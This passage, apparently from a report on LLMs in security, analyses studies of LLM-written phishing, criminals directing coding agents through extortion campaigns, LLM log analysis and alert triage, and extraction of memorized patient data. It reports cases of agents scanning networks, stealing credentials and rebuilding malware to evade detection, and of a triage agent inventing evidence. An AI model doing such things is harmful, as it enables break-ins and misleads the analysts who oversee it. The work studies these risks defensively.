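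Still, the models had improved quickly. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of the automated emails needed no changes, compared with 25% of those from their 2023 work. Czybik and colleagues report that the earlier study had 112 participants, and that up to 44% clicked on emails written by GPT-4 and up to 79% on the best emails written by people. The two studies had different participants, so comparing them doesn't measure the improvement exactly.

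Czybik and colleagues presented a far larger test at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. They ran it with TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular phishing training for 7,741 employees. A web search for each employee's email address found public information about 4,010 of them. Most of these people got an email that LLMs had tailored to them. For each of 100 others, chosen at random, a senior researcher spent five minutes looking for information and two minutes writing the email. The remaining employees got one of two generic emails, one written by an LLM and the other by a person.

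Of the recipients, 10.0% clicked on the tailored LLM emails and only 3.7% to 4.1% on the generic ones, which Czybik and colleagues describe as almost triple the click rate. However, most recipients of the generic emails were people about whom the search had found no public information, and these people clicked less often than others even on the same generic email. The detailed results allow a fairer comparison among only the people with public information.

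| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Tailored, by LLMs | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, by an LLM | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, by a person | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |

The tailored LLM emails had a click rate of 10.4% among those delivered (the published 10.0% is the rate among all those sent). The two generic emails together had a rate of 5.9%, so tailoring by LLMs raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8, which is a real effect but much smaller than the headline suggests.

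The person who spent seven minutes on each email did more than twice as well as the LLMs, which seems to contradict the earlier tie. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. Czybik and colleagues assumed an attacker who avoids commercial services to stay hidden, so they used small open models that run on a single graphics card. When they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles. Their result is therefore a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

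Even these small models made sense for an attacker who wants a lot of clicks. Tailoring 3,310 emails by hand at seven minutes each would take about 386 hours, while the LLMs did it for about three cents an email. The LLM-written emails would suit an attacker who needs any one password from a large organisation, but one who needs the finance director's password would probably still do better to write the email by hand, or at least check what the model has written.

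More public information did not make people easier to fool. Czybik and colleagues split the recipients of tailored LLM emails into three groups by profile length. The click rates were 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for the longest. They found that with longer profiles the models paraphrased more and drifted from the facts, which made the emails vaguer. People with a large public presence may also have learned to ignore unsolicited invitations because they get more of them. The generic emails support this explanation only weakly, because the difference among their recipients was small enough to be chance.

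The university had warned its staff about the training a week before the first emails, which probably lowered all the click rates. It had also exempted the emails from its spam filter, which could have raised the rates. But when Czybik and colleagues ran their emails through the filter, it flagged only 1 of 3,949, so the exemption probably made little difference.

### Ratings, clicks and losses

Other studies asked people what they thought of LLM-written emails. Francia and colleagues had 180 working adults in the US supply details about their jobs, which GPT-4o used to write phishing emails to them. The emails had four levels of detail, from just the workplace's name to the name of a colleague and a project they shared. Between the lowest and highest levels, the average rating of how convincing the emails were rose from 56.6 to 64.3 out of 100, and the share of responses in which participants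 said they would open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%.

The participants knew that the emails were fake, and nobody sent them to a real inbox. Even the lowest of these figures is about three times the click rate for tailored LLM emails at TU Braunschweig. The people and emails were different, but the gap is a good reason not to treat stated intentions as forecasts of behaviour. The study also had no emails by human writers, so it can't show how much better an LLM does than a person. It is more useful for showing how personal details affect an email, which depends on whether they fit. About two thirds of participants' comments on these details were favourable, and the rest often concerned details that were wrong or vague.

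It found that, among responses that did not choose the link, the share choosing to report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share choosing to delete it rose from 14% to 20%. This should worry a hospital's security team because, if staff behave this way at work, the team would receive fewer reports of the emails most likely to succeed.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues compared about 18,000 LLM-written emails with 4,000 real phishing messages from an industry database. In their user study, participants rated the LLM emails higher on eight measures and found them less suspicious. But a message usually gets into such a database because somebody recognised it as phishing, so the best human-written ones may be missing, which would bias the comparison somewhat in favour of the LLM emails.

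None of these four studies measured stolen passwords or money. The probability of a click is only the first of the two probabilities that make up p, and Malloy and Tegawende note that a click often isn't enough to compromise a computer, because other safeguards check links and block automatic downloads. A hospital can work to lower the second probability even though it can't control the criminal's model. Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring a second proof of identity besides the password, giving each account only the access its owner needs, and dividing the network so that one stolen account doesn't give access to all of it.

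### Agents that carry out break-ins

In 2023, Yao and colleagues wrote that LLMs had no direct access to operating systems. At the time, a model could advise an intruder or write code, but a person had to run it. Coding agents removed that limit, and an intruder with access to a victim's network can now have an agent run commands there.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, for almost every step of a series of extortions. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, collected passwords, moved through networks and copied data. It also analysed the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000.

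Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched what each had done to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They found that most of the activity was preparation. Of the accounts, 69% had used Claude to develop tools for an attack, mainly malicious software, while only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer on a victim's network to others. Lack of access to an agent doesn't explain this difference, since 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

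The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier. They calculate the score by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, and that better detection may account for some of the rise. Activities such as lateral movement also carry extra weight in the score, which partly explains why the accounts doing them were rated the riskiest.

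Their observation about orchestration depends less on the score. An espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 used 30 of the catalogued techniques, and several low-risk accounts used even more. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude Code that let the agent carry out successive stages of an attack and decide what to do next. The catalogue has no entry for this orchestration, so a defender who only counted techniques would have missed what made the group dangerous.

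Criminals and activists were working in a similar way by the period covered in Anthropic's September 2026 report (December 2025 to August 2026). Intruders whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters crime group took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. A lone activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations and broke into at least 14. The Russian group that automated its phishing also had agents check whether security products could detect its malware, and rebuild the malware when they did.

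People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic adds that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so an agent's independence is a poor measure of the harm done. Independence mainly affects the cost of an attack. Anthropic argues that automation lowers this cost and leaves the likely payoff about the same, which makes previously marginal targets worth attacking. The hospital porter became a phishing target for this reason, and a small clinic with little money could become a target for extortion.

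### What a provider's own cases can show

A company that runs a model can see details of an attack that the victims and outside researchers can't, such as which parts the criminal gave the model and which requests the model refused. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of attack is possible and that somebody has tried it. Anthropic's cases prove this for break-ins in which agents do most of the work. Yao and colleagues had no comparable cases in 2023.

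These reports are much weaker evidence of how common such attacks are. Anthropic writes that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues used a broader sample, but included only banned accounts with enough detail to identify techniques. Neither sample shows what share of attackers use LLMs, or how many tried and failed. A headline such as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* is true of the actors in the report, but does not establish that small actors in general can now do the same.

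Anthropic's records also miss a lot of misuse, because they don't cover attackers who use another company's model or run an open one on their own computers, as Czybik and colleagues assumed a careful criminal would. Some misuse of Claude is hard to attribute because criminals steal the digital keys that paying customers use to reach the model, so their activity appears under the customers' names. The activist who attacked political parties used stolen keys for a month.

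The cases also do not measure uplift, meaning how much the model added to what the attackers could already do. Anthropic judges that a year earlier these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. Its investigators know the field and may well be right, but they could not observe what the same attackers would have done without the model. A better test would give people of similar skill the same practice network, let half use an LLM, and compare how far each half got.

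Figures from people who investigate break-ins regardless of which model the attacker used would also help. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches includes some of the results from Guru and colleagues, so the two reports do not confirm each other where they draw on the same banned accounts.

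## Defensive use: reading security logs

In event B, the hospital's security team has an LLM read the server logs for signs of a break-in. This defensive use is a security concern because the team relies on a model that can make errors. If the model misses an intruder's traces and nobody else reads those lines, the intruder stays in the network. The hospital could be worse off than before if the team trusts the model and stops checking the logs itself.

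Security teams use LLMs for many other jobs. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that detect intrusions, malware and phishing emails, and systems that find and patch flaws in programs. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 security practitioners at 17 organisations and collected 15 uses for LLMs. The interviewees found LLMs most practical for writing incident reports and summarising news about threats. They also saw promise in alert triage, deciding which alerts to investigate and which to close. About half imagined an LLM finding anomalies in logs by itself, but they rated this hard to achieve.

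### From a log line to an alert

A log is a file to which a program adds a line whenever something happens. A line usually gives the time, the machine and a short message. These five invented lines come from the hospital's mail server.

```
02:14:07 mail01 login failed user=jmorris from=203.0.113.45
02:14:09 mail01 login failed user=jmorris from=203.0.113.45
02:14:12 mail01 login ok user=jmorris from=203.0.113.45
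02:14:15 mail01 backup job=118 finished size=42GB
02:15:40 mail01 forward rule added user=jmorris to=box9@example.net
```

The first step is parsing, which separates the fixed part of each message (the template) from the parts that vary.

| Lines | Template | Variable parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | T1: login failed user=\* from=\* | jmorris, 203.0.113.45 |
| 3 | T2: login ok user=\* from=\* | jmorris, 203.0.113.45 |
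| 4 | T3: backup job=\* finished size=\* | 118, 42GB |
| 5 | T4: forward rule added user=\* to=\* | jmorris, box9@example.net |

A parser can be too coarse or too fine. If it merged T1 and T2 into "login \*", the later steps could no longer distinguish a failed login from a successful one. If it made a separate template for every user, it would produce thousands of templates. *Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023) found that most deep-learning detectors did somewhat better when the parsed logs kept normal and abnormal sequences distinct, but that a very large number of templates made learning harder.

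The software then groups related lines into sessions. Grouping by user gives jmorris the sequence T1, T1, T2, T4 and leaves T3 in its own session. Some logs have no identifier to group by, so the software cuts them into windows of, say, 20 or 120 lines. A window covering all five lines here would put the backup in the middle of the jmorris session.

Next, a detector scores each session and flags the unusual ones. A simple detector might count how often each template appears, which gives (2, 1, 0, 1) for jmorris, and check how rare that combination has been. The combination in this session is suspicious even though no single line is alarming, since people mistype passwords and staff sometimes forward their mail.

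An LLM can then explain the flag in words, such as "two failed logins and a successful one from the same address at 2 a.m., then a rule that forwards this user's mail outside the hospital". Every part of that explanation comes from the log. If the model added that the address belonged to a known criminal group, it would be inventing evidence.

Finally, the alert goes to an analyst, ideally with the original log lines attached. The analyst can check facts that the log doesn't contain, such as whether Dr Morris is at a conference abroad and set up the forwarding on purpose. The analyst then closes the alert or escalates it for further investigation.

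### Where an LLM fits and what it costs

An LLM can take over one of these steps or several. Older parsers such as Drain, which sorts lines with a tree of fixed depth, need no LLM. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) cites several LLM-based parsers, including LILAC, which caches templates so that the LLM doesn't have to generate the same one twice. An LLM can also judge the raw lines without parsing them first. It then reads text that an intruder may have written, such as a user name typed into a login page, which could contain a prompt injection.

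An LLM can explain its verdict more readily than older methods such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and outputs little more than a score. An LLM agent can also search for related log lines before it reaches a verdict.

Volume is the main obstacle to having an LLM read all the logs. *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (Patel, 2026) measured the time and price per prediction for several methods. If the hospital's systems produce 1,000,000 sessions a day and predictions are made one at a time, those measurements imply the following.

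| Method | Time per session | Time for a day's sessions | Fees per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain and a random forest | 0.3 ms | 5 minutes | none |
| DeBERTa, a small language model trained for the task | 12.4 ms | 3.4 hours | none |
| Llama 3 on the team's own computer | 156 ms | 43 hours | none |
| GPT-4 with a detailed prompt | 890 ms | 10 days | $8,400 |

The fees exclude the team's own hardware, and the team could shorten the times by running many predictions at once. GPT-4 is also an old model, so its price is a poor guide to what a team would pay now. But it took about 3,000 times as long as the random forest, and a moderately faster LLM would not close that gap. One manager told Thurner and colleagues that with millions of logs a day, "we can't just dump tons of gigabytes in there". It costs much less to run a cheap detector on every session and give the LLM only the sessions the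 detector flags.

### Why almost all the alarms are false

Suppose 10 of the hospital's 1,000,000 daily sessions are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious sessions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Each day it will catch 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 malicious sessions and raise 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of sessions that are malicious (the base rate), then

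precision = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p)).

When p is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add one true alarm every ten days. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more, as the next table shows. The table is based on ten minutes of an analyst's time per alarm.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision | Analysts' time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
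| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,668 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 168 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 18 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 3 hours |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,000 harmless sessions, three analysts working eight-hour shifts could review all the alarms, but ten of every eleven alarms would still be false. At a rate of 1%, the hospital would need more than 200 analysts.

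Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted LLMs to err on the side of false alarms, because a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary check. This makes sense when a model sorts a few hundred alerts, but if it reads a million sessions, even a slight bias towards false alarms would produce more of them than anybody could check.

For the same reason, accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a useless measure here. A program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% of the hospital's sessions correctly. *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 detected intrusions with more than 95% accuracy after seeing a few labelled examples. An error rate of 5% would mean 50,000 wrong answers a day at the hospital, and the accuracy figure can't be used to work out how many of the ten attacks the model would catch.

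### Experiments on public logs

Researchers usually report F1 instead, which is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R, the detection rate). It equals 2PR / (P + R), given here on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 also depends on the base rate. In HDFS, a widely used set of logs from a distributed file system, about 2.9% of entries are abnormal, according to *LogGD* (2022). The hospital's detector would score about 85 on data with that share of anomalies and 0.2 on the hospital's own logs.

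In *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection*, Li, Wang and Lu (2026) tested many detectors on logs from HDFS and two supercomputers, BGL and Thunderbird. They trained the detectors on earlier logs and tested them on later ones, as a hospital would have to do.

| Method | Average F1 on the three datasets |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B, trained on labelled logs | 99.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on labelled logs | 99.1 |
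| DeBERTa, trained on labelled logs | 98.3 |
| An LLM with instructions to reason step by step | 60.9 |
| An LLM with a few examples in the prompt | 59.8 |
| An LLM with instructions only | 57.6 |

Training on labelled logs made a far larger difference than the size of the model. DeBERTa scored within a point of the top two LLMs, though it is much smaller. The scores for prompting may even be too high, because Li and colleagues left out answers that were neither "normal" nor "abnormal", and a real team would still have to deal with those sessions. Training didn't guarantee a good result. The smallest GPT-2 model they tested found only 5% of the anomalies in Thunderbird, while the next size up found 99%.

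Patel's comparison included an older method, Drain with a random forest, which scored 95.1 on HDFS, 91.2 on BGL, 88.6 on Thunderbird and 86.4 on Spirit, another supercomputer. GPT-4 with a detailed prompt and five examples scored 93.8, 91.5, 89.7 and 87.9. The two are practically tied, and the older method is far cheaper to run. DeBERTa beat both on all four datasets.

But Patel's study is a weak source. Patel claims in the introduction that the detailed prompt brought an improvement of 8–12%, although the results show about three points. On HDFS, GPT-4 also scored lower with 1% of the labels as examples (89.1) than with none (91.2), which Patel doesn't explain. Given only instructions, Llama 3 averaged about 81 on the three datasets that Li and colleagues also used, compared with 57.6 in their study. The prompts differed and the models probably did too, so a team that wants to rely on prompting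 should test it on its own logs. *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025) reports that three published LLM methods found no true anomalies on certain datasets.

Le and Zhang noted in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022) that most deep-learning detectors already reported F1 scores above 90 on HDFS. They re-examined five of these detectors, found that the results depended heavily on choices such as how to select training data and group log lines, and concluded that the problem was not solved. Researchers have nevertheless kept using the same few datasets, as a table of detectors in *LLM4Log* (2026) shows. It is now hard to tell from a score of 99 which detector is better, because there is almost no room to score higher.

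The datasets also contain the wrong kind of anomaly for event B. Their labels mostly mark machine malfunctions, and a failing disk tends to produce error messages that a healthy one never does. Someone who logs in with a stolen password produces ordinary log lines in an unusual order. *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (2021) distinguished these contextual anomalies from lines that are odd in themselves. It tested methods that learned without labels, and none scored much above 30 on BGL's contextual anomalies. Newer models may do better, but an overall score can hide failures on the cases that a security team cares about.

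Performance on new systems is harder to judge. When the hospital installs a new laboratory system, it has no labelled logs to train on. Splitting a dataset by time tests a model on some unfamiliar lines, as *Try with Simpler* (2023) points out, but those lines still come from the same machines. The results for prompting without examples are more relevant, since the model has had no training on that system's labels. They range from Li and colleagues' average of 57.6 to Patel's 91.2 for GPT-4 with the detailed prompt on HDFS. Even these scores may be too high, because the logs have been public for years and could be in the models' pretraining data.

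An LLM that can parse a new log format can still misinterpret the entries. One manager interviewed by Thurner and colleagues described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft to anyone who doesn't know the backup schedule.

### Sorting the alerts

LLMs are more likely to be worth their cost in triage, because there are fewer items to read and each takes an analyst several minutes. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested this on recorded logs from a simulated company. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's systems.) They gave LLM agents 1,247 alerts, including 225 from an attack. The agents could search the surrounding logs before closing or escalating each alert.

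Five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which made a few searches and then decided, did best. The search records help explain why. One of the more elaborate agents dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when a search returned something. It treated an empty result as evidence that the alert was harmless, although it may only have searched for the wrong thing. Asking an agent to review its own verdict made it less accurate. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones.

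Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system in which one agent gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. A second agent receives the evidence but not the first one's reasoning, and challenges the verdict. A third makes the final decision, and may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the search has been thorough enough. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

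This is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it looks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules about web-server errors, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating everything from those two rules and closing the rest would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, for an F1 of about 99 against AIDA's 95.8. Real web servers produce such errors for harmless reasons too, so this shortcut would fail in most organisations. AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts. Five is too few for a reliable rate, as Tsegai and colleagues say, but one of the missed alerts concerned an intruder gaining higher privileges on a machine, which a hospital would especially want to catch.

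The debate between agents also seems to contribute less to the improvement than one would expect from the design. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system, using less than a fifth of the computation. The other two agents mainly removed false alarms. AIDA scored 92.7 on a second simulated attack with different activity, which is encouraging, although the logs come from the same family of datasets.

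Suppose the hospital used AIDA as a second filter on the 10,000 false alarms and 9.9 true ones from the detector above, with the same error rates as in the test. AIDA would pass on about 117 false alarms and 9.6 true ones each day, at a daily cost of roughly $1,100. Three analysts could check that many. But precision would be under 8%, compared with 94.8% in the test, because attacks are so much rarer among the hospital's alerts. The error rates could also be quite different on real alerts.

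### What analysts do with the model's answer

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that people can make when they rely on automated advice. An error of commission is following wrong advice, for example when an analyst locks a doctor's account because the model mistook a backup for theft. An error of omission is missing a problem that the tool did not flag. Omissions are harder to notice because people usually have no reason to look at a closed alert again.

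*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how professionals behave. Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested the company's phishing agent with 167 security analysts, each of whom judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Some analysts saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and others worked without them. Bono planted some wrong verdicts among the agent's.

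| Planted error | Analysts who saw the agent's verdict | Analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email, labelled harmless | 46% wrong | 17% wrong |
| Harmless email, labelled malicious | 54% wrong | 48% wrong |

The small difference in the second row could be chance. The first row shows that the analysts were much more likely to miss an attack after the agent had labelled the email harmless. They had been told that about 95% of such verdicts were correct, so their trust was reasonable on average, but it made them much less useful as a check on the agent.

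Bono instead argues from the same result that Microsoft's product loses little by closing the emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to anyone, because analysts would mostly agree with the classification. But the analysts still caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had classified as harmless. If the agent detected 80 of every 100 malicious emails, a full review would recover about 11 of the other 20. Whether that review is worth the time depends on how many harmless emails the analysts would have to read to find those 11. Skipping the harmless emails accounted for most of the productivity gain, which Bono estimates at 3.1 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute.

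Earlier research gave some reason to expect professionals to be less prone to overreliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of it when experts did their usual work than when paid volunteers did unfamiliar tasks. Bono's participants were professionals whose pay depended partly on accuracy, yet the effect was large. However, they were new to the agent and were judging another company's mail.

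A trial in a working team gives a more favourable picture. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's security team and built an agent that looked up evidence and drafted reports on alerts. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts that they chose themselves. They reused at least some of the draft's text in 91% of their reports but kept its verdict in only 67%. In all seven cases where the agent and the analyst directly disagreed, the agent had labelled the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless.

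Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that the analysts did not trust the agent blindly. It is good evidence that they questioned its alarms, but much weaker evidence about errors like those Bono planted, because the counts imply that the analysts accepted all 38 drafts in which the agent called an alert harmless. The agent may have been right all 38 times, but nobody re-examined the alerts independently, so the trial can't show whether the analysts missed an attack.

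The analysts often knew things that the agent had no way to look up. They closed 26 of the 40 alerts it called uncertain as harmless, and 15 of those involved a kind of network tunnel that students at this university routinely set up. The estimate that the agent saved 30–50% of the analysts' time is rather unreliable because it compares measured times with the analysts' recollections of how long the work used to take. One of the three main users estimated that, without the agent, a routine alert took 8 minutes and a complex one 20 to 30, and took a median of 20.6 minutes with it.

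The agent invented evidence at least once, naming a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst found out only by asking where the address came from. In another case, an alert's reference notes mentioned a known piece of malicious software as an example, and the agent reported it as though it had been found on the computer in question. The second error is harder to catch because the software is real and only the claim that it was found on the computer is false.

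Asking the model for reasons doesn't reliably solve this. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A confident tone can also mislead. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues had 58 people without professional security experience judge emails or network traffic with and without an LLM. They did better overall with the LLM, but accepted confident answers more readily whether or not the answers were correct.

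Banstola and colleagues made checking easier by attaching screenshots of the pages that the agent had consulted. The analysts had hardly used the agent until then, and afterwards they kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of their reports. The language model could not produce images, so a screenshot proved that the lookup had happened, but not that it was relevant. A genuine page about the malicious software would have looked just as convincing in the report that wrongly said the software was on the computer.

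The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. Security analysts are often tired and short of time, and a few of those who spoke to Thurner and colleagues admitted they did not always check the model's output. One manager expected reviews to disappear gradually, as people skipped one, found that nothing went wrong and skipped the next.

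One remedy is to have analysts decide before they see the model's verdict, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce overreliance. Doing this for every alert would lose most of the time saved, so a team might do it for a random sample of the alerts that the model closed. Because attacks are rare, this would be a slow way to find missed ones. In the hospital's case, AIDA would close about 9,900 alerts a day and wrongly close one attack roughly every three days, so a daily sample of 100 would find a missed attack about once a year. The team would learn much sooner by planting harmless imitation attacks in the logs, as Bono planted wrong verdicts, and counting how many reach an analyst.

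## Internal vulnerabilities: memorized private data

Memorization means that a model's parameters store specific training text, so the model can reproduce it. In event C, the hospital's fine-tuned model outputs a patient's telephone number from its weights, so someone can get the number without access to the patient database.

### Why a model stores a rare string

On most text, a model can lower its loss, the average of −log p(next token), by learning general patterns. For example, hundreds of the hospital's letters contain "please do not hesitate to contact us", so learning that phrase lowers the loss on all of them. But general knowledge of English or medicine doesn't help a model predict a patient's telephone number. Suppose a letter has the words "Mrs Okafor's number is" before ten digits, each digit is one token, and the model gives every digit a probability of 0.1. The loss is then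 −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 per digit, or 23 for the whole number. Training can lower it only by changing the weights so that the model predicts these digits after these words.

Training also corrects the model most strongly where it is most wrong. The model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model gives the right token probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1, which is −0.9 when p is 0.1 and −0.01 when p is 0.99. A single step is usually too small to store the number, and training on later text changes the weights in other ways, but training repeats the correction each time the number appears in the data.

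A model can't memorize all of its training text, but this limit doesn't protect any one patient's data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that they stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits using random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits for synthetic facts. At 3.6 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Developers have trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, or less than 0.002 bits of capacity per token, so most of the text can't be in the weights word for word. But a random ten-digit number takes only 33 bits, so the same model would have room for about 870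 million of them, or 190 million at 0.8 bits per parameter.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured three factors that make memorization more likely, using the GPT-Neo models, whose training text is public. The test gave each model the beginning of a passage from that text and checked whether the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

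- Repetition: the share of passages that the model completed rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies. The models rarely completed passages with only a few copies, but it did happen.
- Model size: a model ten times as large completed an extra 19 percentage points of the passages.
- Context: the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the passages after seeing 50 tokens and 65% after seeing 450.

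These rates are far higher than for typical text because Carlini and colleagues chose many repeated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of its whole training set. To check whether large models were simply better at guessing, they gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6%, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. *Shared Path* (2025) found the same effect of context in multilingual models, with a few exceptions.

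Because more context makes a model more likely to reproduce memorized text, the person with the best prompt in the hospital example is somebody who already has most of the letter. A nurse who pastes in an old letter to start a new one may get the number without wanting it. An outsider who knows only Mrs Okafor's name can give the model much less context.

### Extraction, membership inference and leaks from the conversation

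Extraction means recovering memorized training text by querying the model. Researchers' definitions of it differ mainly in what the person doing it already has.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, call a string s of N tokens *extractable* from a model f if there is some prefix c for which

s = arg max f(s′ | c), taken over all strings s′ of N tokens.

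In words, s is the most likely continuation of c. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, add that the adversary must be able to construct the prompt without access to the training data. By contrast, they call text x *discoverable* if the model produces it when prompted with a prefix p that precedes it in the training data. Testing for this requires the training data, so the test suits a hospital checking its own model better than it represents what an outsider could do. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that the test also works better on models that continue a text than on chatbots, which reply to it.

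Membership inference is an attempt to learn whether a particular record was in the training data, without necessarily recovering any of it. The attacker typically checks whether the model predicts the record unusually well. Knowing that a record was included can be harmful by itself. If the hospital trained a model only on letters from its HIV clinic, anyone who could show that Mrs Okafor's letter was among them would learn something about her health.

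In Morris and colleagues' experiments, membership inference was always easier than extraction. For some models, it scored 0.97 out of 1 even though the researchers could extract nothing. But membership inference gets harder as the training set grows, and the researchers' formula predicts that for most modern LLMs it does no better than chance on the average record. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary web text, but much less so about Mrs Okafor's number. In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues found that training text was on average hardly more predictable than other text, yet the model had memorized particular passages. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) cites a unique name and telephone number that appear in only a few documents as an example of memorized text that raises more serious concern.

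The assistant might also repeat a number that a doctor typed earlier in the conversation or that a search added to the prompt. This is a leak, but the model need not have memorized the number. The hospital can usually tell whether the model did by asking the same question in a new conversation with search turned off. If the number came from a retrieved document, the hospital should change who can retrieve that document, because retraining the model would not fix the leak.

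### How many tries it takes

Tests for discoverable text mostly use greedy decoding, in which the software picks the most probable token at every step and therefore always gets the same answer. Most chatbots instead pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so that asking again can produce a different answer. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, adapted the definition to this. If one sample contains the string with probability q, then n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and it appears at least once with probability

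1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

They call the string (n, p)-discoverable if this is at least p.

Suppose the hospital's model, given the opening of Mrs Okafor's letter, produces her number once in every 1,000 answers. Then q = 0.001, and an outsider who asks 1,000 times has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting the number at least once. About 3,000 tries would raise this to 95%. A greedy test would probably have missed the number, because some other answer was more likely. Hayes and colleagues found a real case where greedy decoding missed a training passage because the model ranked one of its tokens second most likely. With random sampling, the model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, so an attacker would need about six tries on average.

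The outsider still has to work out which of the 1,000 answers is right. Hayes and colleagues note that people can often check sensitive strings by other means. Calling all 1,000 numbers would be slow and conspicuous, but if the right number recurs and the wrong ones vary, the outsider can pick the most frequent one. Someone who knows the area code and guesses the other seven digits has a one in 10 million chance of being right. Picking one of the model's 1,000 answers at random raises that to one in 1,000, a 10,000-fold improvement.

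A daily limit on queries becomes less effective over time. At 50 questions a day, the outsider has a 5% chance of success on any one day but a 63% chance over 20 days. The limit would need to apply over long periods and across accounts.

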